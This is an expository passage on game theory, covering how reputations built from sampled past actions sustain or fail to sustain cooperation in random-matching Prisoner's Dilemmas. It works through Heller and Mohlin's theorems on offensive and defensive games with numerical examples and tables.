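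The main example is a public good. Each member can work or shirk, and working leaves the worker worse off but benefits everyone else. Members can also send each other money, losing one cent of every dollar sent. Paying those who work still leaves a free-rider problem, because a member who neither works nor pays benefits from the others' work while the other members fund the payments.

Suppose that in a community of 100, each member's work costs that member 1 and gives the other 99 a total benefit of 3. If 95 people work and five neither work nor pay, each worker gets 1.85 on average and each shirker gets 2.88. Payments among workers can make some better off than others but cannot raise their average. The community could punish the shirkers by stopping work, but then everyone would lose the benefit.

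A compulsory fine on people who don't contribute solves this problem because it can push shirkers below the average without taking anything from the others. In the example, a fine of 2 leaves each shirker with 0.88. A rich outside employer can also restore provision by paying everyone who works and nobody else, provided that people know the employer will pay. If the money comes from a large group of payers, each of whom may be committed to paying nothing, the payments stop and people stop working.

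Defecting on everyone is not population dominant in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when players recognise each other. The others can refuse to cooperate with Bob while still cooperating with each other, so he gets 0 and they get nearly 1. If everyone sees all actions, sufficiently patient normal agents can keep cooperating however large the community is.

This changes if cooperation also benefits bystanders, as when clearing a neighbour's drain protects the rest of the street from flooding. Let helping cost C, give the partner B, and give every other member X. Suppose that everyone helps everyone except Bob. Two members who help each other gain B − C each. Bob misses this, but he gets X from each of their two acts of help, while they get no bystander benefit from those acts. He therefore does better than they do whenever

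X > (B − C) / 2

With B = 3 and C = 1, exclusion no longer works as a punishment once the bystander benefit exceeds 1.

### Information about the partner at hand

All of Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility results for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma assume that players learn nothing from the matching process about their current partner's past. In the anonymous model, players couldn't use such information because they don't know who their partner is. When players recognise each other, the extra signals can contain almost anything about the community's history, but their content cannot depend on who the current partner is. A player's knowledge of her partner must therefore come from her own memory or from news about everyone.

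Heller and Mohlin drop this assumption. When Carol meets Bob, she sees k of his past actions, so two bits about him can replace thousands of bits about the community. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if players learn their current partner's social standing from an outside source, cooperation is possible even in an infinite population.

The source does have to be outside Bob's control. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that anonymous players who choose whether to disclose signals about their past actions almost always defect if they live long enough. Carol also learns less from a few sampled actions than she would from a reliable label. Whether those actions are enough to sustain cooperation depends on whether she gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector.

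## Comparing the gain from defecting on cooperators and on defectors

When Carol sees some of Bob's past actions, she learns a little about what he is likely to do next. If he is going to cooperate, she gains g by defecting, and if he is going to defect, she gains l by defecting too. In any Prisoner's Dilemma with random matching, the first thing to check is whether g or l is larger. Heller and Mohlin prove that if g is larger, all normal agents in their model defect, however many of each other's past actions they see.

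### Offensive and defensive games

A game is offensive if g is larger than l, so the main temptation is to exploit an honest partner, and defensive if l is larger than g, so the main temptation is to protect oneself against a dishonest one. The names come from Dixit's *On Modes of Economic Governance* (2001), which studies how traders can keep each other honest where the courts don't work. Other economists, including Takahashi, call offensive games submodular and defensive games supermodular.

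Suppose two traders agree to advertise a joint sale, and each campaign costs the trader who runs it 5. One campaign brings each trader 4 in extra sales, but two bring each only 7 because many customers see both. If a trader skips his campaign while his partner runs hers, he saves 5 and forgoes 3, a gain of 2. If his partner skips hers too, he saves 5 and forgoes 4, a gain of 1. The game is offensive because the gain from defecting is larger when the partner cooperates. In units where mutual cooperation gives each trader a payoff of 1, g is 1 and l is 0.5.

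Suppose two craftsmen build a cart together, one making the wheels and the other the frame. Careful work again costs 5. The cart is worth 3 more to each of them if only one is careful, and 7 more if both are, because good wheels are worth more on a sound frame. A craftsman now gains 1 from careless work if his partner is careful and 2 if his partner is careless, so this game is defensive, with g at 0.5 and l at 1. Games tend to be offensive when one person's effort can replace the other's, and defensive when each person's effort makes the other's more valuable.

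Dixit suspected that real dealings are more often defensive. His model has a large population on each side of the market, such as buyers and sellers, and cheats may get a lasting bad label that everyone can see. In a defensive game, honesty or cheating on one side encourages the same on the other. In an offensive game, honest buyers can tempt sellers to cheat, which seems plausible, but dishonest buyers can also make sellers honest, which Dixit found harder to believe. He offered no data to support his suspicion, and cases like the joint sale are easy to find.

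### How the partner's likely behaviour changes the gain

If Carol thinks that Bob will defect with probability p, her expected immediate gain from defecting on him is

g(1 − p) + lp = g + (l − g)p

In an offensive game with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, the expected gain from defecting is 2.3 − 0.6p, which falls as Bob becomes more likely to defect. In a defensive game with g = 1 and l = 3, it is 1 + 2p, which rises with p.

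| Probability that the partner defects | Gain in the offensive game | Gain in the defensive game |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 1.70 | 3.00 |

Carol also loses something by defecting, since it goes into her record and some later partners will treat her worse. Let R be this loss. Because later partners don't see what Bob did, R is the same whether he cooperated or defected. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) gives eBay as an example of such records, because its users rate a partner without knowing how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

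Carol wants to defect when her gain is larger than R. If R is 1.5 in the defensive game, she defects on anyone who is more than 25% likely to defect, so she punishes the people she distrusts, which gives everyone a reason to be trustworthy. If R is 2.1 in the offensive game, she defects on anyone who is less than 33% likely to defect, so she cheats the people she trusts and cooperates with the ones she distrusts.

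A player who strictly prefers to cooperate with a certain cooperator and to defect on a certain defector must have

g < R < l

which is impossible unless l is larger than g. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II*, use this kind of reasoning in a model without committed agents. Their players have limited lifespans, see a record of each partner's own actions, and can also take their own record into account. If g is at least as large as l, the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers the prescribed action is universal defection. Takahashi's belief-free equilibrium escapes this conclusion only because its players are indifferent.

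Whether g or l is larger matters much less when the same two people keep meeting. According to studies that Heller and Mohlin cite, fixed pairs are more likely to cooperate if their discount factor is above (g + l)/(g + l + 1). Both games in the table have g + l = 4, so the threshold is 0.8 in each, and by this measure they are equally hard for fixed pairs. With random matching and committed agents, however, full cooperation is possible only in the defensive game. A larger l makes cooperation harder for fixed pairs, but strangers may need a larger l to make punishment worthwhile.

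### Why offensive games end in universal defection

Heller and Mohlin's Theorem 1 shows that, in every offensive game and for every k, the only regular perfect equilibrium is one in which normal agents always defect. This rules out partial as well as full cooperation. An equilibrium is "regular" if the committed agents do not all behave in the same way as everyone else. The proof assumes that normal agents sometimes cooperate in a community with very few committed agents, and derives a contradiction in four steps.

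In equilibrium, normal agents must favour defectors. In Heller and Mohlin's sense, this means that each agent has a cut-off, defects on partners whose probability of defecting is below it, and cooperates with partners whose probability is above it. Suppose that Alice instead cooperates with partners who defect with probability 10% and defects on partners who defect with probability 60%. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, she would gain 2.24 by defecting on a partner in the first group, but gains only 1.94 by defecting on one in the second. She can therefore earn 0.30 more for every defection that she moves from the second group to the first. She would still defect just as often, so her record would look the same and later partners would treat her no differently. Because she could profit from this change, her original behaviour cannot be part of an equilibrium.

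All normal agents therefore defect equally often. If Bob defected more often than Carol, he would gain at least l from each extra defection. Normal partners would treat him no worse than her, because they favour defectors. Only committed agents could reward Carol for her better record, and with k = 2 in the same game, they would have to make up more than about a quarter of the community to outweigh Bob's gain. Bob would therefore earn more than Carol, but all normal agents must earn the same in equilibrium.

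Normal agents all defect equally often, so their records differ only by chance, and a record only helps identify committed agents. Suppose that normal agents defect about 35% of the time and that 2% of the community is committed. Half of the committed agents defect 20% of the time and the other half 80%, whatever they see. With k = 2, a partner who shows no defections will defect on Alice with probability 34.8%, one who shows one defection with probability 35.2%, and one who shows two with probability 37.2%. In general, partners whose sampled actions are all defections are the most likely to defect.

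Normal agents favour defectors, so they treat a partner best when his sample shows only defections. A player who always defects shows such a sample to everyone he meets, so normal agents treat him at least as well as they treat each other. He also gains g or l in every encounter in which a normal agent in his place would have cooperated. If committed agents who would punish him are rare enough, he earns more than normal agents. That cannot happen in equilibrium, so normal agents never cooperate.

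In offensive games, letting people see more of each other's past actions doesn't help sustain cooperation. If Alice could see 200 of Bob's actions, she would almost certainly recognise a committed defector, but her immediate gain from defecting would be lowest against that kind of partner. Observers need a different kind of information. For example, seeing how Bob's past partners treated him can restore cooperation in some of these games.

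The theorem assumes that players respond to very small differences in payoff. In the example with 2% committed agents, Alice's gain from defecting is only about 0.014 lower against a partner she has observed defecting twice than against one she has not observed defecting. People who overlook such differences might keep cooperating for some time.

### Why the committed agents have to differ

The proof requires regularity because it works only if records carry at least some information about who will defect. Suppose that all of a committed agent's partners defect at the same rate. A set of committed strategies is regular if, whatever that rate is, at least one of the strategies makes the agent defect at a different rate. Two kinds of agents who ignore records, one defecting 20% of the time and the other 80%, meet this condition. A single kind never does, because there is always some rate that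 its followers would match, such as 50% for agents who toss a coin.

Without regularity, some cooperation can survive in an offensive game. In Heller and Mohlin's example, g is 2.3, l is 1.7 and players see one past action. All of them, normal and committed, defect with probability 10% after seeing cooperation and 81.7% after seeing a defection. The rate of defection q must reproduce itself:

q = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.817q, so q ≈ 0.353

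People therefore cooperate in about 65% of encounters. If one player defects at a different rate x, partners defect on him with probability 0.1 + 0.717x, and his average payoff is approximately

0.73 + 0.304x − 0.430x²

A player's payoff is highest, at 0.78, when x is also 0.353. He would get 0.73 by always cooperating and 0.60 by always defecting, so nobody wants to change.

Because everyone follows the same strategy, a partner's record doesn't help predict what they will do, and players are indifferent as in Takahashi's equilibrium. If the committed agents differ from each other, a partner who has defected is slightly more likely to defect again. Alice can then do better by ignoring records and defecting on everyone 35.3% of the time. Her overall rate of defection stays the same, so partners treat her as before, but more of her defections are against people who are likely to cooperate,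 which gains her more.

Full cooperation fails in offensive games even without regularity. Committed agents who mix sometimes defect, while normal agents almost never do, and this difference is enough to make a record of defection evidence that a partner is committed.

### When players can react to their own past

Theorem 1 also depends on the restriction to stationary strategies. Players who cannot react to their own past have stable habits, so frequent past defection predicts frequent future defection. Without the restriction, a player who has just defected several times might be about to cooperate.

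Heller and Mohlin examine this possibility in a more conventional model. Play starts at a known date, players discount the future and see their partner's last k actions, and any strategy is allowed. In this model, they can prove only that full cooperation is impossible when g is larger than l.

If normal agents almost always cooperate, a partner with a clean record will almost certainly cooperate, so defecting on him gains nearly g. Players cooperate with him only if R is at least that large. A partner whose last k actions were all defections has a real chance of being committed and defecting again, so defecting on him gains clearly less than g. This gain is also less than R, so normal agents cooperate with him too. A player who always defects then gets 1 + g in most rounds, while everyone else gets about 1.

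This reasoning doesn't carry over to partial cooperation. If normal agents often defect, most bad records belong to them, and what a bad record predicts depends on how they behave. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that some cooperation may survive in offensive games if normal agents are more likely to cooperate the more they have recently defected and the more their partner has recently cooperated.

The gain formula shows why this might work. Suppose that Bob has recently defected and will now cooperate with probability 80%, while Erin has a clean record and will cooperate with probability 50%. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, defecting gains Carol 2.18 against Bob and 2.00 against Erin. She has more reason to defect on the person with the worse record, as she would in a defensive game. Such an equilibrium would be strange, because people would be most trustworthy just after they had cheated. Heller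 and Mohlin do not construct one, so this kind of partial cooperation remains only a possibility.

In a defensive game, players don't need this reversal, because defecting is already more attractive against a partner with a bad record. But normal agents still have to leave some defections unpunished, so that punishments don't keep leading to more punishment.

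## Building the strategy mix that sustains full cooperation

In a defensive game, normal agents can keep cooperating if they see at least two of each partner's past actions. Heller and Mohlin prove this in their Theorem 2, and they show that normal agents must respond to what they see in the following way:

| Defections in the sample (m) | What normal agents do |
|---|---|
| 0 | All cooperate |
| 1 | A share q defect and the rest cooperate |
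| 2 or more | All defect |

The share q can arise in two ways. The population may contain strict agents, who defect on anyone who shows at least one defection, and lenient agents, who defect only on people who show two or more. Then q is the proportion of normal agents who are strict. Alternatively, all normal agents may follow the same strategy, and each defects with probability q when she sees exactly one defection.

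A single defection on Carol's record may only mean that she punished Bob. The community therefore punishes single defections often enough to deter cheating, but rarely enough that the punishments die out.

### Why each response matters

Under full cooperation, almost every sample is clean, so normal agents must cooperate when they see no defections.

Suppose that everyone also forgives a single visible defection, with k = 2, g = 1 and l = 3. Bob now defects at random in a fraction α of his encounters. He gains g each time, and a partner punishes him only if both sampled actions are defections, which happens with probability α². His average payoff is

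1 + gα − α² · [1 + l(1 − α) + gα]

where the bracket is what he loses when a partner defects instead of cooperating. If α is small, his gain is proportional to α but his loss is proportional to α², so rare defection pays. Seeing more actions doesn't solve this problem. With larger k, the chance that a partner sees at least two defections is about k(k − 1)α²/2, which still becomes negligible compared with α.

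| Share of encounters in which Bob defects | His payoff if everyone forgives one defection | His payoff if one normal agent in six punishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.010 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 1.062 | 0.948 |
| 14% | 1.067 | 0.918 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even a small minority of strict agents makes every rate of defection unprofitable. In this example, a deviator's payoff falls steadily as he defects more often, as Heller and Mohlin write, but this is not true in general. With k = 10, someone who defects half the time gets about −1.5, because he keeps cooperating with partners who defect on him, while someone who always defects gets 0. But no rate of defection brings the payoff back up to 1, so defecting is still unprofitable.

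The opposite extreme, in which everyone punishes a single defection, fails because punishments multiply. A player takes one action per round, and each new partner looks at k of his past actions, so on average k later partners see any given action. If they all defect in response, one defection leads to k more. Each of those goes on the punisher's record and leads to another k. With k = 2, one defection leads to 2, then 4, then 8. If 1% of the community toss coins and all normal agents are strict, normal agents defect in 99.7% of their encounters in the only steady state.

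If only a share q of normal agents punish a single defection, each defection leads to about kq more. If q is below 1/k, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − kq) defections, including the first.

When normal agents see one defection, some defect and others cooperate, so in equilibrium they must be indifferent between the two actions. The gain from defecting must therefore equal R, the later loss from having a defection on one's record. A partner who shows two or more defections is more likely to defect now, because normal agents almost never show that many. In a defensive game, this raises the gain from defecting against him but leaves R unchanged, so normal agents strictly prefer to defect. By the same reasoning, they strictly prefer to cooperate with a partner whose sample contains no defections.

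### How large q has to be

Let p be the chance that a partner who shows exactly one defection will defect in the current match. The expected gain from defecting against him is lp + g(1 − p).

To find R, suppose that Alice defects on this partner. On average, k later partners see her defection. Nearly all of them are normal agents who otherwise see a clean record, so a share q of them defect because of it. Alice cooperates with them, since their own records are almost always clean, and she gets −l instead of 1. Her loss is therefore kq(l + 1). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

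q = [l·p + g(1 − p)] / [k(l + 1)]

These steps leave out rare coincidences, such as two defections in the same sample of a normal agent's actions. The resulting errors disappear as the share of committed agents goes to zero.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, the formula puts q between g/(k(l + 1)) and l/(k(l + 1)). The upper limit is below 1/k, so a punishment strong enough to balance the gain from defecting never makes defections multiply. With g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, q must lie between 1/8 and 3/8. With k = 10, more people see each defection, so only between 2.5% and 7.5% of normal agents need to punish it. Heller and Mohlin's appendix gives q an upper limit of 1/(k(l + 1)), but this must be a misprint for l/(k(l + 1)), because q in their own example exceeds the printed limit.

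The formula gives q for a given p, but p also depends on q. When more agents punish single defections, more normal agents have a defection on their records. A visible defection is then weaker evidence that a partner is committed, so p falls. The formula, however, gives a larger q when p is larger, so the two relations cross only once. Heller and Mohlin show that for every possible mix of committed agents, exactly one q satisfies both.

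### A community with a few coin-tossers

Heller and Mohlin work through a case with k = 2, g = 1 and l = 3 in which the committed agents, a share ε of the population, cooperate or defect with equal probability in every encounter. One sixth of the normal agents are strict and the rest are lenient. The table gives how often each kind of player shows zero, one or two defections, leaving out terms of order ε².

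| Partner | No defections | One defection | Two defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Strict agent | 1 − 3.5ε | 3.5ε | 0 |
| Lenient agent | 1 − 0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0 |
| Average over the population | 1 − 1.75ε | 1.5ε | 0.25ε |

These numbers reproduce themselves, as a steady state requires. A strict agent defects whenever she sees at least one defection, so she defects in 1.75ε of her encounters. A lenient agent defects only when he sees two, which happens in 0.25ε of his. Because a sample contains two actions, the chance that it includes a defection is about twice as high, 3.5ε for the strict agent and 0.5ε for the lenient one. Averaging over all three kinds of player, the chance of seeing exactly one defection is

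0.5ε + (1/6) · 3.5ε + (5/6) · 0.5ε = 1.5ε

If ε is 1%, about 150 out of 10,000 partners show one defection. Around 50 of them are coin-tossers, 58 are strict agents and 42 are lenient agents. Such a partner is therefore committed with probability 1/3, and since a coin-tosser defects half the time, p is 1/6. The 25 partners who show two defections are almost certainly all coin-tossers.

Now compare the gain and the loss from defecting on everyone who shows one defection. The average gain per round is

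1.5ε · (3 · 1/6 + 1 · 5/6) = 2ε

and the average loss is

q · 2 · 1.5ε · (3 + 1) = 12qε

The immediate gain and later loss from defecting on a partner with one visible defection are equal when q is 1/6, the share of strict agents assumed at the start. Dividing both by 1.5ε gives 1.33 for a single occasion. The loss is still 1.33 when the sample is clean or contains two defections, but the gain is 1 in a clean sample and 2 in a sample with two defections. Normal agents therefore have a clear reason to cooperate when the sample is clean and to defect when it contains two defections.

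Strict and lenient agents do equally well overall. Against coin-tossers, a strict agent defects three quarters of the time and averages 0.5, while a lenient agent defects a quarter of the time and averages −0.5. The strict agent also gains by defecting on normal agents who show a defection, most of whom were about to cooperate. But she shows a single defection seven times as often as a lenient agent and is punished more for it. If 1% of the community are coin-tossers, both kinds average about 0.982 per round, compared with 1 in a community without committed agents. The coin-tossers themselves average about 0.5.

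Two thirds of the people whom strict agents punish for a single defection are normal agents, who defected only in response to other people's records. This mutual punishment accounts for part of what normal agents lose, but it stays limited because each of their defections leads, on average, to only a third of a further defection.

### Other payoffs and other committed agents

The same calculation works for any defensive game with coin-tossers and k = 2. Let M be the probability of seeing exactly one defection, divided by ε. Coin-tossers contribute 1/2 to M. Normal agents defect at a rate of (1/4 + qM)ε, because they defect on the quarter of coin-tossers who show two defections and on a share q of everyone who shows one. They contribute twice that rate, so

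M = 1/2 + 2(1/4 + qM), or M = 1/(1 − 2q)

The probability that a partner with one visible defection is a coin-tosser is (1/2)/M, and he defects half the time, which gives

p = (1 − 2q)/4

Putting this into the general formula for q yields

q = (3g + l) / (8 + 10l − 2g)

For g = 1 and l = 3, this is 6/36, or 1/6 again. If g rises to 2.5 while l stays at 3, q is 10.5/33, or about 0.32. Nearly a third of normal agents must then be strict, because cheating a cooperator is more tempting. Each defection leads to about 0.64 further defections, and normal agents defect about 1.1 times for every coin-tosser, compared with 0.5 when g is 1.

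The incentives are also weaker. R is now about 2.55, while the gain from defecting is 2.5 if the partner's sample is clean and 2.75 if it shows two defections. Normal agents still have the right incentives, but an agent who defects once against a partner with a clean sample loses only about 0.05 overall.

Changing the committed agents has a smaller effect than changing the payoffs. Nearly everyone they meet has a clean record, so their effect depends on how often they defect on people with clean records. If they all do so with probability β, the chance p becomes (1 − 2q) · β(1 − β). Agents who defect 10% of the time produce the same q as those who defect 90% of the time, about 0.141 when g = 1 and l = 3. The frequent defectors are easier to recognise, but they seldom show exactly one defection.

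The product β(1 − β) is largest for coin-tossers, and a mix of several kinds of committed agents cannot raise p above its value for coin-tossers alone. With k = 2, q therefore lies between 0.125 and 0.167 when g = 1 and l = 3, and between 0.313 and 0.318 when g = 2.5 and l = 3. In these games, a community whose q is close to the right value will still be close to it if the kind of committed agent changes.

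### How the population returns to the right share

The community can reach q without anyone calculating it. Heller and Mohlin show that strict agents earn more than lenient ones when the share of strict agents is below q, and less when it is above q. Any smooth process in which the more successful strategy spreads will therefore move this share towards q. The next table shows why this happens in the community with coin-tossers where g = 1 and l = 3.

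| Share of strict agents | People showing one defection, per coin-tosser | Chance that such a person defects (p) | Gain from defecting on him | Later loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 22.5% | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 20% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 1.5 | 16.7% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 2 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 5 | 5% | 1.10 | 3.20 |

When strict agents are rare, a defection on an agent's record does that agent little harm, so punishing single defections is worthwhile. As strict agents become more common, a recorded defection does more harm, and a partner with one defection is less likely to be a coin-tosser. Both changes make strictness less worthwhile. If more than half of normal agents were strict, the community could not stay near full cooperation, because each defection would lead to more than one other. Heller and Mohlin's result therefore covers starting shares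 between 0 and 1/k.

Their comparison covers only strict and lenient agents, but other strategies can matter if the community starts far from q. At a share of 10%, R is 0.80, less than the gain of 1 from cheating a partner with a clean sample, so an occasional cheat would do better than either kind of agent. When the share exceeds 25%, R is above 2, and it is no longer worthwhile to punish even coin-tossers who show two defections. Between 12.5% and 25%, the best strategy is always to be strict or lenient, and the population moves towards 16.7% as Heller and Mohlin describe.

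This movement can be slow, because strict and lenient agents behave differently only when they see exactly one defection. If 1% of the community are coin-tossers and 25% of normal agents are strict, strict agents earn only about 0.015 less per round than lenient ones. This difference shrinks in proportion to the share of coin-tossers. In the meantime, cooperation doesn't require the exact share of strict agents, because normal agents prefer to cooperate with clean partners anywhere in this range.

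### Two kinds of agent or one kind that randomises

A mix of strict and lenient agents produces the same average behaviour as a population in which everyone randomises. How committed agents treat people with a defection on record determines which of the two populations is an equilibrium.

The more often Alice punishes single defections, the more likely she is to have a defection on her own record when she meets a partner who has one. Suppose this makes the partner more likely to defect on her. In a defensive game, she then gains more by defecting on him, so punishing more often makes punishment more profitable. Always punishing single defections and never punishing them are then both better than sometimes punishing them, so the population has to contain two kinds of agent.

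This is what happens with coin-tossers. In the example with q = 1/6, a partner who shows one defection will defect with probability 1/6 if he sees a clean sample of Alice's actions. If he also sees one defection of hers, the probability is

(1/3) · (1/2) + (2/3) · (1/6) = 5/18

or about 28%. Coin-tossers behave as before, but one in six of the normal agents now defects too.

Randomising works if the committed agents respond in the opposite way. Suppose they cooperate half the time when they see a clean sample, but almost always cooperate with someone whose sample shows one defection. The 28% then falls to about 11%, which is below 1/6. Alice does better by punishing some single defections and ignoring others, and in equilibrium every normal agent punishes with probability q.

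The difference matters only when both partners show a defection, which happens in fewer than one encounter in a thousand if 1% of the community is committed. The payoffs are so similar in both versions that an outside observer would need a great many encounters to tell whether a community contains two kinds of agent or one.

### What "essentially unique" means

Heller and Mohlin describe their combination of strategies as essentially unique. Any perfect equilibrium with full cooperation in a defensive game with k of at least 2 must include the responses in the first table of this section. All normal agents cooperate at m = 0 and defect at m of 2 or more, and on average they punish a single defection only some of the time. The combination is only "essentially" unique because q varies with the committed agents, and because either two kinds of agent or one kind that randomises can produce these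 responses.

This excludes some rules that seem more sensible, such as forgiving up to three defections out of 20 observed actions and punishing four or more. Under that rule, Bob could defect occasionally at almost no risk, just as he could when everyone forgave one defection out of two. Someone has to punish a partner who shows a single defection, and if that is worthwhile for anyone, it is strictly better for everyone to punish a partner who shows two.

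The harsh response to two defections depends on committed agents being very rare. With k = 20 and a noticeable share of committed agents, many normal agents would show two defections by chance, so two defections would no longer be strong evidence against an agent. The theorem avoids this problem by holding k fixed while the share of committed agents goes to zero.

The uniqueness result also assumes that strategies are stationary. Without that assumption, a similar mix still sustains full cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin cannot prove that it is the only one. They conjecture that some of its features would still hold, such as cooperating with partners who have clean records and usually forgiving a single defection.

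The theorem applies only to full cooperation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in defensive games, and the uniqueness result does not exclude equilibria in which normal agents cooperate part of the time.

### When g equals l

If g and l are equal, the strategy mix still sustains full cooperation, but it is no longer the only one that does. The gain from defecting is g whatever the partner is likely to do, so p drops out of the formula:

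q = g / [k(g + 1)]

With g = l = 1 and k = 2, q is 1/4 and R is 1. An agent who is indifferent after seeing one defection is also indifferent after seeing none or two, because she gains 1 by defecting in each case. The step showing that defection is strictly better at m = 2 therefore fails, and many other responses become possible, including ones like those of Takahashi (2010) and Dilmé.

Suppose normal agents defect with probability 25% when they see one defection and 50% when they see two. If Bob defects in a fraction α of his encounters, his partners defect on him with probability α/2. He gains α from his own defections and loses 2 · α/2 from theirs, so he gets 1 however often he defects. If he always defects, for instance, he gets 2 from half of his partners and 0 from the rest, which averages 1.

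Such a community cannot stop defectors from spreading if they become more common. A normal agent who meets a defector cooperates half the time and averages −0.5, while a defector who meets another defector gets 0. Defectors therefore come to earn more than normal agents as their numbers grow. Heller and Mohlin note that universal defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when g equals l.

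When l is larger than g, normal agents again have strict preferences after seeing zero or two defections, but these preferences are slight if l is only a little larger. With g = 0.99, l = 1.01 and a few coin-tossers, an agent who defects once against a partner with no observed defections gains 0.99 and later loses about 0.9925, so she ends up only about 0.0025 worse off.

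## Choosing how many past actions to show

In defensive games, normal agents sustain cooperation by treating two visible defections more harshly than one. If they see only one past action, they cannot tell a partner who defected once from one who always defects. Full cooperation then depends on who the committed agents are, and is possible only when defecting is not too tempting.

### Seeing a single action

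With k = 1, normal agents cooperate with a partner whose sampled action was cooperation, and a share q of them defect if it was a defection. The others cooperate whatever they see. Suppose that Bob always defects. Everyone he meets sees a defection, but a share 1 − q cooperate with him anyway, so his average payoff is

(1 + g)(1 − q)

Since normal agents get about 1, this strategy is unprofitable only if q is at least g/(1 + g).

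Deterring Bob takes a larger q than deterring someone who defects once, because Bob loses less from each punishment. Alice, who normally cooperates, loses l + 1 each time she is punished. Bob defects on the partner who punishes him, so he gets 0 instead of 1 + g. With g = 1 and l = 3, each punishment lowers Alice's payoff by 4 and Bob's by 2.

Intermediate rates of defection don't need a separate check. Someone who defects in a fraction α of encounters gets

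1 + gα − qα · [1 + l − (l − g)α]

In a defensive game, the graph of this payoff against α curves upwards, so the best rate is either 0 or 1. If always defecting is unprofitable, so is defecting some of the time.

The community cannot simply raise q until Bob is deterred. Normal agents punish a visible defection only if they expect to gain enough from punishing, and that gain depends on the probability p that their partner defects again. The formula for q from the previous section therefore still applies, with k = 1.

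### How the committed agents affect the result

Let r be the probability that a committed agent defects on someone with a clean record. Heller and Mohlin define β as the average of r² over the committed agents, divided by the average of r. Their Proposition 4 shows that, with k = 1, full cooperation is a perfect equilibrium in a defensive game if and only if

g ≤ β

If we randomly pick one of the committed agents' defections against partners with clean records, β is the probability that the same agent will defect against the next such partner. Frequent defectors get more weight because they commit more of the defections.

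If all committed agents defect 50% of the time, β is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If they all defect 99% of the time, β is 0.99. If half of them defect 10% of the time and the other half 90%, the average of r is 0.5 and the average of r² is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, so β is 0.82. Committed agents who always cooperate don't affect β, because they lower both averages by the same proportion.

Normal agents also have some defections on their records, because they punish others. Each defection leads on average to q more, so only a share 1 − q of visible defections come from committed agents, and p = (1 − q)β. Putting this into the formula for q gives

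q = [g + (l − g)β] / [l + 1 + (l − g)β]

Bob gains nothing by always defecting if this is at least g/(1 + g). The l cancels, so the condition simplifies to g ≤ β.

The table shows the results for a game with g = 0.6 and l = 3.

| Committed agents | β | Share who punish a defection (q) | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defect 10% of the time | 0.10 | 20% | 1.28 |
| All toss a coin | 0.50 | 35% | 1.05 |
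| Half defect 10% of the time, half 90% | 0.82 | 43% | 0.91 |
| All defect 99% of the time | 0.99 | 47% | 0.85 |

Cooperation survives in the last two communities but not in the first two. Committed agents who defect more often make cooperation easier to sustain, because seeing a partner's past defection is then a better reason to defect against that partner. More of the normal agents therefore punish defections, which deters Bob.

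At least one committed strategy must sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, so β is always below 1, though it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Some mix of committed agents therefore supports full cooperation in a defensive game if and only if g < 1. Heller and Mohlin write this condition as g < 1 in Proposition 2 and g ≤ 1 in their introduction, but only the strict version follows from their definitions. In the running example, with g = 1 and l = 3, Bob gets 1.2 by always defecting if the committed agents are coin-tossers, and still slightly more than 1 if they defect 99% of the time.

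A similar limit, which approaches 1 as players become more patient, applies when observers see only the partner's most recent action.

### Adding a second action

With k = 2, a player who always defects shows two defections to everyone he meets. All normal agents defect on him, so he gets 0 whatever q is. This response deters habitual defection, so the community can use q to deter isolated defections.

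This also works against players who defect only some of the time. In any defensive game with k = 2, q is at least g/(2(l + 1)), so someone who defects in a fraction α of encounters gets at most 1 − α². Defecting at any positive rate is therefore unprofitable.

The difference is large when defecting is tempting. With g = 2.5, l = 3 and coin-tossers as the committed agents, a player who always defects gets about 1.24 if observers see one action and 0 if they see two. With two observed actions, the committed agents still influence q, but they no longer determine whether full cooperation is possible.

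Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, also model people who judge others on several actions. In their model, people can sustain cooperation by looking at more than one action and forgiving some bad ones, which they call "look twice, forgive once" (Penn Today). Heller and Mohlin's strategy mix is less forgiving, because some normal agents punish even a single defection.

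### Longer samples

A larger k lowers q, but kq, the average number of further defections that each defection causes, stays between g/(l + 1) and l/(l + 1). The next table covers the case where g = 1, l = 3 and the committed agents are a very small number of coin-tossers.

| Actions seen (k) | Share who punish a single defection (q) | Further defections (kq) | Coin-tossers among partners who show one defection | Later loss from one defection (R) | Payoff from defecting in 5% of encounters |
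|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.333 | 1 in 3 | 1.333 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 0.257 | 1 in 36 | 1.028 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.250 | 1 in 1,350 | 1.001 | 0.68 |

Longer samples deter repeated cheating better. If Bob defects in 5% of encounters, a partner who sees two of his actions will hardly ever see two defections, but one who sees ten will see at least two about 9% of the time.

But longer samples deter isolated defections less. A coin-tosser shows exactly one defection out of ten only about 1% of the time, so nearly everyone with such a record is a normal agent who once punished somebody. Normal agents therefore gain little more by defecting on this partner than on one with a clean record. R has to equal the gain from defecting on this partner, so it falls almost to 1, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. An isolated defection against a partner with a clean record leaves the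 player 0.33 worse off overall when k = 2, but less than 0.001 worse off when k = 10.

The result for k = 10 is so extreme partly because coin-tossers rarely show exactly one defection in ten actions. Committed agents who defect about 6% of the time do so more often, but they raise the overall loss only to about 0.02. No other mix of committed agents raises it further in this game. People who ignore such small differences might cheat occasionally.

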